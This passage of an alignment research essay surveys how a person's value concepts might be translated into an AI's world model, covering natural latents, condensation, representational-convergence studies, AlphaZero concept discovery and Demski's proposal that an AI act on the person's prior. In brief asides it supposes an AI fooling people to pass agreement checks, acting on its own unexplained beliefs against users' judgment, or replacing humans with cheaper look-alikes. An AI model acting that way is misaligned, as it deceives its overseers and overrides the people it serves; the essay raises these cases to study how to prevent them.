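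The median is not a natural latent. Coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both have a median of heads, but the second lands heads more often, so knowing the median doesn't make the batches independent. The theorem still applies because Λ′ only has to be redundant.

An error can also be serious even when the uncertainty is only a small number of bits. If 12 percent of cases are 50/50 and the rest are certain, the average uncertainty about a yes-or-no variable is 0.12 bits, and the best guess is wrong 6 percent of the time. As with approximate causal abstraction, someone has to work out how much the errors reduce utility.

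### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent can otherwise be anything. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part follows from the previous theorem. Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so Bob's determines Alice's.

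For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This is allowed because X₁, once fixed, can't vary with X₂, so it mediates trivially. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it already mediates, it is natural.

A weather model could use the first thermometer's reading to explain why two thermometers agree. That would be strange, but the model would still predict the readings perfectly well, and Alice wanted a guarantee that covers every Bob, including one who uses such a model.

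If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural over the same observables, each determines the other, so they carry the same information under different labels. This helps to rule out the map that swapped "happy" and "sad", because f₁ and f₂ connect each value of a latent to observations that Alice and Bob share. If one value goes with laughter and the other with tears, swapping the labels produces an obvious mismatch. The neighbour's identical radiators are also ruled out, provided the observables are readings from the person's own flat.

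Alice can check her side without knowing anything about Bob's architecture. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to science, where a theorist who uses natural latents can expect them to carry over to a later theory, as long as her predictions about the relevant observables were right and the later theory explains how those observables are related. Similarly, a value defined on a natural latent should carry over when a better AI replaces the current one.

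The theorems guarantee that the information exists, but they don't show how to find it. Bob's latent might be the complete internal state of a huge network, and temperature could be a function of that state without anyone knowing which one. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. They also expect many systems to represent natural latents directly. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, which suits a system that can pass only a little information between its parts, and the largest redundant variable, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. Their expectation is an intuition about what training favours, and the theorems don't establish it.

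### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. A pair X₁ and X₂ has an exact one only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this to two older measures from information theory. In 1973, Gács and Körner asked how much information two people could each compute with certainty, one looking only at X₁ and the other only at X₂. In 1975, Wyner asked how much information a variable must carry to make X₁ and X₂ independent. With C_GK for the first quantity and C_W for the second,

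C_GK ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ C_W

where I(X₁; X₂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that each observable gives about the other. Gács and Körner's quantity corresponds to perfect redundancy and Wyner's to perfect mediation. An exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal.

The three quantities are seldom equal. Suppose two gauges always show the same random bit. All three quantities equal 1 bit, and the shared bit is a natural latent. Now suppose the second gauge shows an unrelated random bit one time in a hundred. The mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but C_GK falls to 0. Every combination of readings is now possible, so no informative function of one gauge is certain to match a function of the other.

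In this case the approximate theory copes well. The first gauge's reading mediates perfectly, and the second gauge leaves about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. But some errors have a floor. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates it for two observables that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The example is two people who watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. Any latent that fully explains the relation between their feeds has a part that one feed alone doesn't reveal. With equal errors for the two feeds, that part is at least

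½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits

At a correlation of 0.8, this redundancy error is 0.42 bits. It rises towards half a bit as the feeds become more alike, and is zero only when they are identical. At the same correlation, allowing a mediation error of 0.05 bits, which leaves that much of the relation unexplained, reduces the redundancy error to about 0.26 bits. But for nearly identical feeds, no latent can get both errors below about 0.21 bits.

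This calculation measures redundancy by I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), the information the second feed adds about the latent once the first is known. Wentworth and Lorell use H(Λ | X₁), which is always at least as large, so the lower bound applies to their definition too.

Half a bit can matter very little, as the example of a die shows. Suppose two people each roll the same biased die a million times. Pooling the rolls halves the variance of each person's estimate of the bias, a gain of half a bit however many rolls they started with. After a million rolls, that half-bit affects the estimate at around the fourth decimal place. A person who cares only whether the die is badly loaded loses almost nothing by not pooling, unless the bias is very close to her threshold for "badly loaded".

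Temperature in a gas is a favourable case because each chunk contains many molecules. Wentworth and Lorell's other example is a system in which some feature persists while everything else is thoroughly mixed. Early and late observations then both reveal that feature but share little else. How observations are grouped also matters. One roll of a die is weak evidence of its bias, but 500 rolls are good evidence, so the bias is much closer to natural over two batches of 500 than over 1,000 separate rolls.

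### Condensation: many latent variables at once

A natural latent is one variable, but a person's world model contains thousands, each about a different part of the world. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with a collection of latents. It starts from "given" variables X₁ to Xₙ and labels each latent Λ_S with the set S of givens it helps to produce.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions, and each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook with a tag that matches any of a visitor's questions, and the only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to write those up once, in a notebook tagged for both subjects. The clerk then doesn't have to fetch the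 same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latents and the amount of text is entropy. The conditioned score for a set of questions A is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | every Λ_T where T contains S and more)

where the sum covers every S that shares at least one member with A. The conditioning is there because the clerk always has the more widely tagged notebooks to hand when reading a narrower one. The latents must be enough to reconstruct the givens, so the score can't fall below H(X_A), the entropy of the answers themselves. A perfect condensation reaches that minimum for every A.

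*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen at random from the two words in that topic (cat and dog, or hammer and saw). The topic contains one bit of information, and each choice of word within the topic adds another. The table compares the number of bits used by three ways of storing this information.

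| Question about | Minimum | Each word filed whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the scheme that files the topic under all three words reaches the minimum every time. Filing each word whole repeats the topic, and filing the topic under too few words requires a separate copy for word 1.

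Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same givens correspond, though not necessarily latent by latent (Theorem 5.15 in his paper). For each set S of givens, the latent labeled S and all latents whose labels contain S, taken together in either condensation, determine the corresponding group in the other.

The word example shows why the bundle is necessary. One person might record whether word 1 comes first or second alphabetically within its topic. Another might do the same but reverse the answer whenever the topic is tools. Both schemes are perfect, but the second person's note about word 1 gives no information by itself about the first person's, because the two topics are equally likely. If they also know the topic, each can translate the other's note. Similarly, an AI may have all the information needed to determine a value without any single variable containing it.

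The approximate version, Theorem 6.8, covers condensations that fall somewhat short. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes informally what follows for "almost perfect" condensations. These have only a few latents, meet a set of approximate independence conditions, and allow each latent to be worked out from any large enough group of the givens it contributes to. In one example, the latents are the biases of several dice, and each observation is the total from rolling some of them. The biases can be worked out from many totals, but not from a single one. Allowing a latent to be worked out from many observations suits human concerns better than requiring a full record in each one, since a person's contentment probably leaves weak traces in many places.

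If the latents also contribute to clearly different groups of givens, two almost perfect condensations should match one to one. Without that separation, each latent in one is determined by a small number of latents in the other. Eisenstat illustrates this second case with a random walk, a path made of random steps. Two people who summarise the same path might record its position at different moments. Each entry in one record can then be roughly predicted from a few entries in the other, even though the records share no entries. Similarly, two people might divide a life into stages at different ages. Designers can still translate values between such models if they are willing to compute one human variable from several of the AI's.

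*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a low conditioned score implies the reconstruction and independence conditions. The converse requires a stronger reconstruction condition, so the two standards of a good condensation are close but not equivalent.

Natural latents and condensations can be converted into each other. A natural latent becomes a condensation if we file it under the full set of observables, file each observable under itself, and leave everything else empty. Any error in the condensation comes from the errors in mediation and redundancy. In the other direction, the latents of a condensation that contribute to more than one observable together mediate between the observables, and they can be recovered from any group that leaves out just one observable. They can be recovered from every single observable only if the observables share almost nothing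 beyond what they all have in common. For instance, if words 1 and 2 were also always in the same language, word 3 would reveal the topic but not that language.

Demski points out that some data have no good condensation, even approximately. One example is two independent random bits and a third that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the three determine the last, yet no two share any information, so nothing can go into a common notebook without increasing how much must be read to answer some question. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, which is one of the main reasons people use simple concepts.

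There is little experimental evidence so far. Kirchner scored variables that standard methods extract from small language models. On artificial data with known shared variables, a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity with a few active features at a time, got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. When the shared variable was one of 50 words, a method that finds the broadest patterns of variation did better. Kirchner did not test the claim that matters here, which is that two representations that score well contain the same concepts.

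### The AI is supposed to predict better

The translation theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the shared observables, but the point of using the AI's model was that it predicts better than the person's.

The assumption is weaker than it looks, because X₁ and X₂ need not include everything the agents observe. A person and an AI may disagree about protein folding and still make the same predictions about two thermometers in one room. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, adds that condensation's givens need not be observable. Two agents have to agree that the variables exist, but not on every question about them. People could therefore start from concepts they already share with an AI, such as whether somebody kept a promise, and build on those.

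Approximate agreement raises a harder problem, which Wentworth and Lorell took up in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose two random records are each a million bits long. Alice is sure they are identical. Bob thinks they are almost certainly unrelated but gives a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are copies. If Alice is right, Bob's predictions are worse than hers by only 50 bits out of a million. Yet Alice's model has a natural latent of a million bits, while in Bob's model the records share almost no information, so an empty latent mediates between them almost perfectly.

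Bob would change his mind as soon as he saw two matching records, which makes the case look artificial. A commenter on the post doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would disagree in this way. The objection is fair for everyday matters, where a person and an AI have both seen plenty of evidence. It is weaker for rare events, because neither has much data about them and an AI's actions may suddenly make them common.

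For some values, though, the person's predictions hardly matter. The theorem that a mediator determines anything redundant involves only one probability distribution, which can be the AI's. Suppose a nurse is bad at predicting who will get a fever but can recognise one from a thermometer or from a blood test. If her two methods almost always agree according to the AI's model, and the AI's latent explains how the two measurements are related, then that latent determines whether her methods would indicate a fever. She needs two reliable ways of recognising what she values, but her own model doesn't have to mediate between them.

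### Values that leave no second record

People lack reliable ways of recognising the things they value in the cases that create the pointers problem. In a person's own model, a friend can smile or send a cheerful letter without being happy. Two photographs of the same moment will show the same smile, so the natural latent over the photographs is probably the friend's expression rather than the friend's happiness. Choosing variables by redundancy selects whatever appears in all the observations, which can include a convincing pretence of happiness.

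More evidence often helps. With years of records of a friend's conversation, sleep and choices, we may be able to infer her happiness from either half of them. But a stranger's private grief may affect nothing that anyone else sees. The theory then doesn't guarantee that an AI's model contains that grief, even if a person cares about it.

One reply is to choose finer observables, which makes redundancy easier to satisfy but agreement harder. If the grief lasts an hour, the stranger's brain may carry a record of it at both the start and the end of that hour, so redundancy could hold even though nobody else ever finds out. But ordinary people make no predictions about the detailed states of brains, so the two agents no longer agree on the observables, and nobody can say which function of those states is the grief.

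A variable that fails the condition may still be translatable into a given AI. The "only if" part of the theorem relies on a Bob who might use one observable as his latent, and few designers would build an AI like that. A variable recorded only in X₁ is missing from Bob's latent if that latent is X₂, but an AI that models both observables in detail will often contain it. For example, the contents of a locked diary may have left no trace anywhere else, but an AI that has scanned the diary still represents them. Finding out whether a variable that isn't natural can be translated requires examining the particular AI.

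### Probabilities and interventions

The theorems about natural latents and condensation cover probabilities but not interventions. Wentworth and Lorell draw their conditions as graphs with arrows, but the arrows only show how a distribution factorises. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, it may be a common cause of both or a step on the way from X₁ to X₂, and the same distribution can fit either case. Changing Λ from outside would affect both observables in the first case but only X₂ in the second.

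The barometer problem arises here too. Suppose two barometers read low exactly when the air pressure is low. The pressure is a natural latent over the two readings, because each reading reveals it and nothing else connects them. But the position of the first barometer's needle is also a natural latent over the readings, because it always matches the pressure. By the uniqueness theorem, the pressure and the needle position count as the same variable. They are interchangeable for prediction, but someone trying to prevent a storm has to distinguish them, because moving the needle doesn't change the pressure.

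The gap narrows if the observations include interventions. If a child pushes the first barometer's needle on one day in a hundred, the data will include days when that needle doesn't match the pressure but the readings from several other barometers do. This works only for interventions that have happened often enough to affect the probabilities. An AI's most consequential actions may be ones that nobody has tried, and an average over past cases gives them almost no weight.

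Designers can therefore use natural latents to narrow the search for what a person's word refers to, by discarding variables that don't fit the observations she shares with the AI. They then need the causal tests from causal abstraction to tell the remaining variables apart.

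## The third view: a faithful translation may not exist

Natural latents guarantee a translation only for variables that shared observations reveal more than once. Sceptics think that much of what people value isn't revealed this way, and that a powerful AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

Their case starts with Quine's point that models that make the same predictions can have completely different internals, which philosophers call underdetermination. Quine thought translation had an even worse problem. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit", because a rabbit and its attached parts always appear together.

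Such a difference can leave something a person values without a counterpart. Say a woman believes that her friend is in either a good mood or a bad mood all week, with equal probability. In a good mood he smiles on 90 percent of days, and in a bad mood on 10 percent. An AI's model has no variable for his mood. It keeps only d, the number of days he smiled minus the number he didn't, and gives the chance of a smile tomorrow as

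P(smile) = (0.9 · 9^d + 0.1) / (9^d + 1)

This is 0.5 at the start of the week and 0.82 after one smile, and it always equals the woman's own prediction. But d doesn't determine the mood. After one smile he still has a 10 percent chance of being in a bad mood, and nothing in the AI's model distinguishes those cases from the rest. The AI's model has a counterpart for her estimate of his mood but not for the mood itself, which is what she cares about. It also has no variable we could set to predict what cheering him up would do.

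After three smiles in a row, his mood is almost certain. Natural latents are therefore a good reply wherever evidence accumulates, because the sceptic's example depends on there being little of it.

### Alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, is the best-known defender of a stronger view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looked for the one belief that would explain most of their disagreement. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world's structure leads very different minds to roughly the same concepts. Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

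If that is right, much else would fail besides the attempt to carry values over. An AI can't reliably follow instructions if it can't represent the concepts in them. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that also fitted but needed fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside the AI would find only loose correlations with human concepts, and those correlations would fail in new situations. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky has some hope for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because that concept may be simple enough to translate. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view of AI concepts about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically correct.

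Yudkowsky makes a less sweeping claim in a comment under Wentworth's post. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, an AI with no sense of effort might have no category for "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He counts human values as heavily reflective. Another comment supports this by noting that people care a great deal about emotional states and about having some control over their own futures.

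This version is harder to answer than the quotation. A sceptic who holds it can accept that AI systems will share our concepts of trees and electrons and still expect them to lack a counterpart for the things people most want to protect.

One commenter replied that an AI has to predict people, and what people do depends on their internals too. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict the mistakes students will make on it. Likewise, representing someone's values helps to predict her clumsy attempts to explain them. The reply seems right for concepts that strongly affect behaviour, but it gives less reason to expect a counterpart in the AI's model for a value that rarely does. The commenter also didn't expect the AI to share the values it represented.

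### Missing, too long, or impossible to find

"There is no usable translation" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

There may be no map, because the AI's state doesn't determine the human variable, just as d doesn't determine the mood. In that case, better tools for reading the AI wouldn't help, and the AI would need more information or a different model. This seems unlikely for most ordinary concepts if the AI models the world in much finer detail than people do, because a map can use anything the AI represents.

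A map may also exist but be too long to use. A yes-or-no human variable that depends on n yes-or-no variables in the AI's model could be any of 2^(2^n) functions, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 2^n bits. With 300 variables, that is more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Human concepts aren't arbitrary, since a brain can apply them, so the real figure must be far smaller, but it could still be more than designers could check. Wentworth says this is closer to what Yudkowsky expects, and that he described a complete failure of translation only to simplify the argument. With a long translation, designers would have to get many details right to give an AI the intended goal.

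A short map can also exist without anyone being able to find it. In encryption, for example, a 128-bit key turns a scrambled message back into English, but someone without the key may have to try up to 2^128 possible keys. Nobody designs neural networks to hide their concepts, so finding the map should be easier than that.

In his comment, Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in the direction its builders intend, even with a map of manageable size, and he guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to manage it either. He puts his hope in other techniques, such as finding the part of a network that searches for plans and giving it a new target. So the two may disagree less about how to aim an AI than Yudkowsky thought.

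### Is there one ontology to translate?

To speak of "the AI's ontology" is to assume that the AI thinks in two stages. First O turns an input x into concepts, then R reasons with them, so the whole system is F(x) = R(O(x)). It seems to people that they think this way, though neuroscientists haven't found where one stage ends and the other begins. A neural network may have no such boundary, because each layer further transforms the previous layer's output. Or it may be possible to divide the network at any of several layers, each with a different set of concepts.

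This is a fair objection to anyone who expects to find a list of concepts inside a network. It is a weaker objection to causal abstraction, because the map τ can take any part of the AI's state as input, including variables from several layers. But designers may then have too many maps to choose from. If the best match for "happy" in one layer tracks smiles, and the best match in a later layer tracks what people say about their feelings, someone has to decide which to use, if either.

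### Do different learners converge?

If learners with different designs and data arrived at the same concepts, the sceptic's case would be weaker. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks were converging in this way on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks also had more similar internal representations.

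Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented as most similar. They then found the ten captions that the language model represented as most similar to the image's own caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten images. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

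They offered three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every kind of observation corresponds one-to-one with underlying events. Certain learners that predict which observations occur close together then end up with the same measure of similarity, up to a constant:

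K(a, b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

K is the logarithm of how many times more likely a becomes when b is nearby. If images and words each match events one-to-one, they give the same K, because relabelling events doesn't change their probabilities. Happiness doesn't fit that assumption, since the same smile can go with quite different states of mind. Huh and colleagues had similar doubts, asking how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

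Several groups re-examined the evidence in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that network size alone inflates similarity scores in two ways. With a fixed number of samples, unrelated networks score as more similar when their internal states have more dimensions. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best-matching pair tends to score higher by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually gave.

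Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

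Even the result about neighbours looks weaker in a larger collection. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest are the nearest one percent, and they may not be very similar to the original. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the neighbourhood always covered one percent of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same.

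They read this as agreement about broad categories and disagreement about detail. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to 100 to 250 words. Better language models didn't close it either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. On reasoning benchmarks, the newer ones didn't follow the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, though the trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks.

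The criticism is also disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to separate relations between samples from the distances between them, and reports that the relations converge across the whole collection as well as locally. Its evidence for convergence across the whole collection comes from minimum spanning trees, each of which joins all the samples using links with the smallest possible total length. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that such a tree always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of models they studied, these links made up about 88 percent of those the trees shared, so the global result mostly repeats the local one.

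Shi and colleagues also question the correction for size. On one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of single models, without measuring how well any two matched. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend in CKA kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, and that part of the conflict comes from tests of different strength.

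None of these scores measures whether a translation exists. For example, two models could each record a car's pose as one number and its make as another, but one model multiplies the pose by ten and the other multiplies the make by ten. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbour in one model will seldom be its nearest neighbour in the other, yet rescaling the two numbers translates perfectly between the models. A score of 0.008 is therefore poor evidence that no translation exists, though it may be a sign that the translation is hard to find by comparing neighbours.

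The results on broad categories count against the most extreme version of the alien-concepts view. They fit Yudkowsky's more graded statement quite well, because cars are the sort of thing he expects an AI to represent in a familiar way. None of these studies tested a reflective concept.

### What AlphaZero taught the grandmasters

Images and captions are also a weak test of convergence, because people took the photographs and wrote the text. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data is enough reason to expect agreement about broad categories. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without seeing a human game, is a better test. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the program's internal representations came to correspond strongly to many human chess concepts. This is evidence against the sceptic's view,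 although AlphaZero and human players share a board, rules and a goal.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that human players lack. They treated a concept as a direction v in the space of AlphaZero's internal states. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and solved

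minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal states along the better and worse lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours a direction that involves few of the network's units. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present in the better line. They reversed it for plans that work by avoiding something.

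They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if examples of it helped another AI learn to play similar positions, and new if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one of the remaining examples, White's queen and rooks are massed near a weakened black king, and most players would attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to begin slowly moving pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are difficult to put into words without oversimplifying them.

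Schut and colleagues therefore taught the concepts by example. Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, solved puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and then tried new puzzles. The results suggested that the grandmasters had become better at finding AlphaZero's moves. The researchers observed that many of the new concepts combine familiar ones in ways that go against the usual principles of play.

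This evidence partly supports the sceptic. People have studied chess for centuries, and a program still represented things about it that they had no words for. But experts could learn those things from examples, at least well enough to improve their moves, so a concept can be alien to people and still be translatable.

The study doesn't show how common such concepts are, because its filter discarded any that another AI couldn't learn and its search covered only those that correspond to a single direction in the network. Concepts that humans can't learn would probably be among those the method discarded or never found. The study also tested only four exceptional players, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary people could learn.

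The study also runs in the opposite direction from the one needed to carry values over, because it taught people concepts that only the machine had. Extra concepts in the AI's model don't prevent a faithful map τ, since τ can ignore them. The danger is a concept that people have and the AI's model can't express. Schut and colleagues include this case in their diagram of human and machine knowledge but don't investigate it. Their study does offer a way to make an AI's unfamiliar distinctions clear to people, who could then say whether they care about them.

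### What similar representations leave open

Even if two networks' representations were perfectly similar, designers couldn't tell from that what the representations refer to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light sets off the same internal state as a dog, that state could mean "dog", or it could mean "dog, or horse in poor light". Two networks that both respond this way will look alike whichever meaning is right.

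Some philosophers answer Fodor by saying that what a state represents depends on its function. In Nicholas Shea's version, a system can acquire these functions through learning, and what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. For example, a shop's recommendation system may have a state that rises and falls with its customers' happiness. If the system uses that state only to predict purchases, the state's content may be closer to "about to buy something" than to "happy".

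To find out how a network uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see what happens, which similarity measurements don't do. A state may closely match a human concept even though the later layers don't use it. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which systems behaved alike although their internal representations didn't match. Landau and Keren therefore recommend looking for the parts of a network that use a representation, and they doubt that it makes sense to ask what a state represents apart from any task.

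*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of models share structure but finds the Platonic explanation of it unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events. The 2026 paper objects that representations can't converge on a distribution, because a distribution isn't a representation. This objection seems too quick, because the similarity measure K gives a definite sense in which a network could represent part of the distribution. But K records only which events tend to occur together, so, like a natural latent, it doesn't distinguish a cause of a storm from a sign of one.

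If agreement won't come about by itself, designers may have to build it. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) argues that people and AI systems each form their own picture of the world, and proposes an interface that gives them different jobs. People specify the lasting things the AI should reason about, and the AI infers the events and processes that involve them. The paper divides the work this way so that people can hold the AI to account, not because machines can't do both jobs. A person could insist that her friend appear in the AI's model. But his happiness one afternoon is an event or process, not a lasting thing, so the AI would still decide whether he was happy.

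## Keeping the human's own beliefs and concepts as the frame

In the views so far, an outside observer compares a person's model with an AI's and looks for a map between them. Demski objected, in a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, that what to do when the models differ depends on the person's own preferences. The person may not want an AI to act on a map just because someone else considers it faithful.

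### An AI that starts from the person's prior

Demski's argument concerns the ideal Bayesian agent that Wentworth used to stand for a human. Such an agent judges every action, including an AI's, by what the agent itself expects to follow. Write P_H for its probabilities, P_AI for the AI's, and "a on e" for the event that the AI does a when it sees evidence e. An AI that has learned only the agent's utility function u chooses the action that maximises

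Σ P_AI(s | a on e) · u(s)

where the sum covers all states s of the world. The agent would rather the AI maximised

Σ P_H(s | a on e) · u(s)

Demski proposed this second aim in *Policy Alignment* (2018). The two aims differ when the AI believes something absurd. If it thinks the moon is made of blue cheese, the agent has no reason to trust its plans, even if the AI has learned u perfectly.

Demski argues that using the agent's prior loses nothing if the agent trusts the AI's model. A prior is the set of probabilities someone starts with, and it also determines how much each piece of evidence should change those probabilities. Suppose a woman gives rain a 30 percent chance and believes that a forecasting program is right on 95 percent of wet days and 95 percent of dry ones. When the program predicts rain, her prior implies that the chance of rain is now 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05),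 or 89 percent. An AI that starts from her prior will therefore rely heavily on the program. If she thought the program was no better than a coin toss, the AI would ignore it.

Her prior thus replaces the abstraction map τ. She has beliefs about how well an AI's estimates track the things she cares about, and she can believe that the AI's estimates are better than her own. In his variations on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that also led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed somebody is. For that, they need to believe that the psychiatrist's estimates track the truth. Agreement with their own estimates would be the wrong test, because an AI could pass it by fooling them. Wentworth liked the idea of relying on the human's beliefs about accuracy and thought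 that any solution would have to do so at some level.

*Policy Alignment* gives another reason to keep a person's beliefs and values together. Her choices may not reveal them separately. Suppose a homeowner will spend up to 10 units on sandbags. She may think a flood has a 1 in 100 chance and would cost her 1,000, or a 1 in 10 chance and would cost her 100. An AI that keeps her probabilities will spend up to 10 under either reading. But an AI that replaces them with its own estimate of 1 in 2 will spend up to 500 under the first reading and only 50 under the second, and her behaviour doesn't show which reading is right.

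### Aren't human beliefs too poor for this?

Readers of *Policy Alignment* were not keen on the idea. One, jbash, wrote, "I REALLY don't want that or anything like that." To jbash, the point of having a smarter AI was to reach good outcomes by means its user would never think of, and it should be judged by how happy the user was with the result.

Demski answered that such an AI could still surprise its user. It could search far more plans than she could and tell her the best one, and it could adopt the conclusions of any algorithm whose beliefs she trusted more than her own. Another commenter doubted that the AI would tell the user what its search had found, because she might welcome "the right answer" in general and still think any particular answer was probably wrong. Demski promised a proof that the AI would tell her. The difficulty seems to go away if she judges the policy "report whatever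 the search finds" as a whole, but Demski admits that an AI's full policy may be too large for anyone to understand.

Suppose an AI knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how it knows them. One commenter thought it should obviously buy a ticket. Demski replied that someone who considers the AI unreliable about lotteries has no reason to want it to buy one. The commenter would have been happy with an AI that had the true utility function and true beliefs about the universe, even if it couldn't justify those beliefs to anyone. Demski objected that people would have no grounds for trusting such an AI and might reasonably want to shut it down.

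I find Demski's side more convincing for high-stakes decisions, because a user can't tell an AI that is right but can't explain itself from one that is wrong. But the user loses whatever the AI could have gained by acting on knowledge she would have rejected. A third commenter suggested a practical compromise, in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification whenever they lead it too far from what people would approve. This works when there is time to ask, but *Policy Alignment* includes a case in which the AI must decide immediately on a plan that it expects to go well and people expect to go badly. An AI that has learned only their values carries out the plan, while one that uses their beliefs doesn't.

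In his comment on Wentworth's post, Demski redefined the human prior as the one people would endorse on reflection, rather than the beliefs somebody could extract from a person's brain or behaviour, which he called badly broken. This also gives an answer about the ghosts. People have often had to give up things they valued that turned out not to exist, and they have opinions about better and worse ways of doing it. An AI should learn those opinions and handle the loss in a way people would endorse.

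This answers the complaint about poor beliefs, but it makes the target much harder to find, because somebody has to say what counts as good reflection and people disagree about that too. Wei Dai wrote that he was so confused about what his own prior should be that it might contain nothing he would want an AI to adopt uncritically. Demski replied that a person who knows he is confused also expects to change his mind, so an AI using his prior would work to find arguments that might change his mind. But Demski said he didn't know whether any fixed starting point was worth locking in.

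Wentworth accepted that people would need this sort of philosophical help for the best possible solution, but he rejected Demski's claim that there is probably no general way to find correspondences between models. He thinks a general method could work in most cases and return an error in the others, though he sees no obviously correct way to handle the errors. For everyday values the two proposals should mostly agree, since a person shown a good map will usually endorse it, but they differ when she doesn't trust a map that is good.

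### Kosoy's construction

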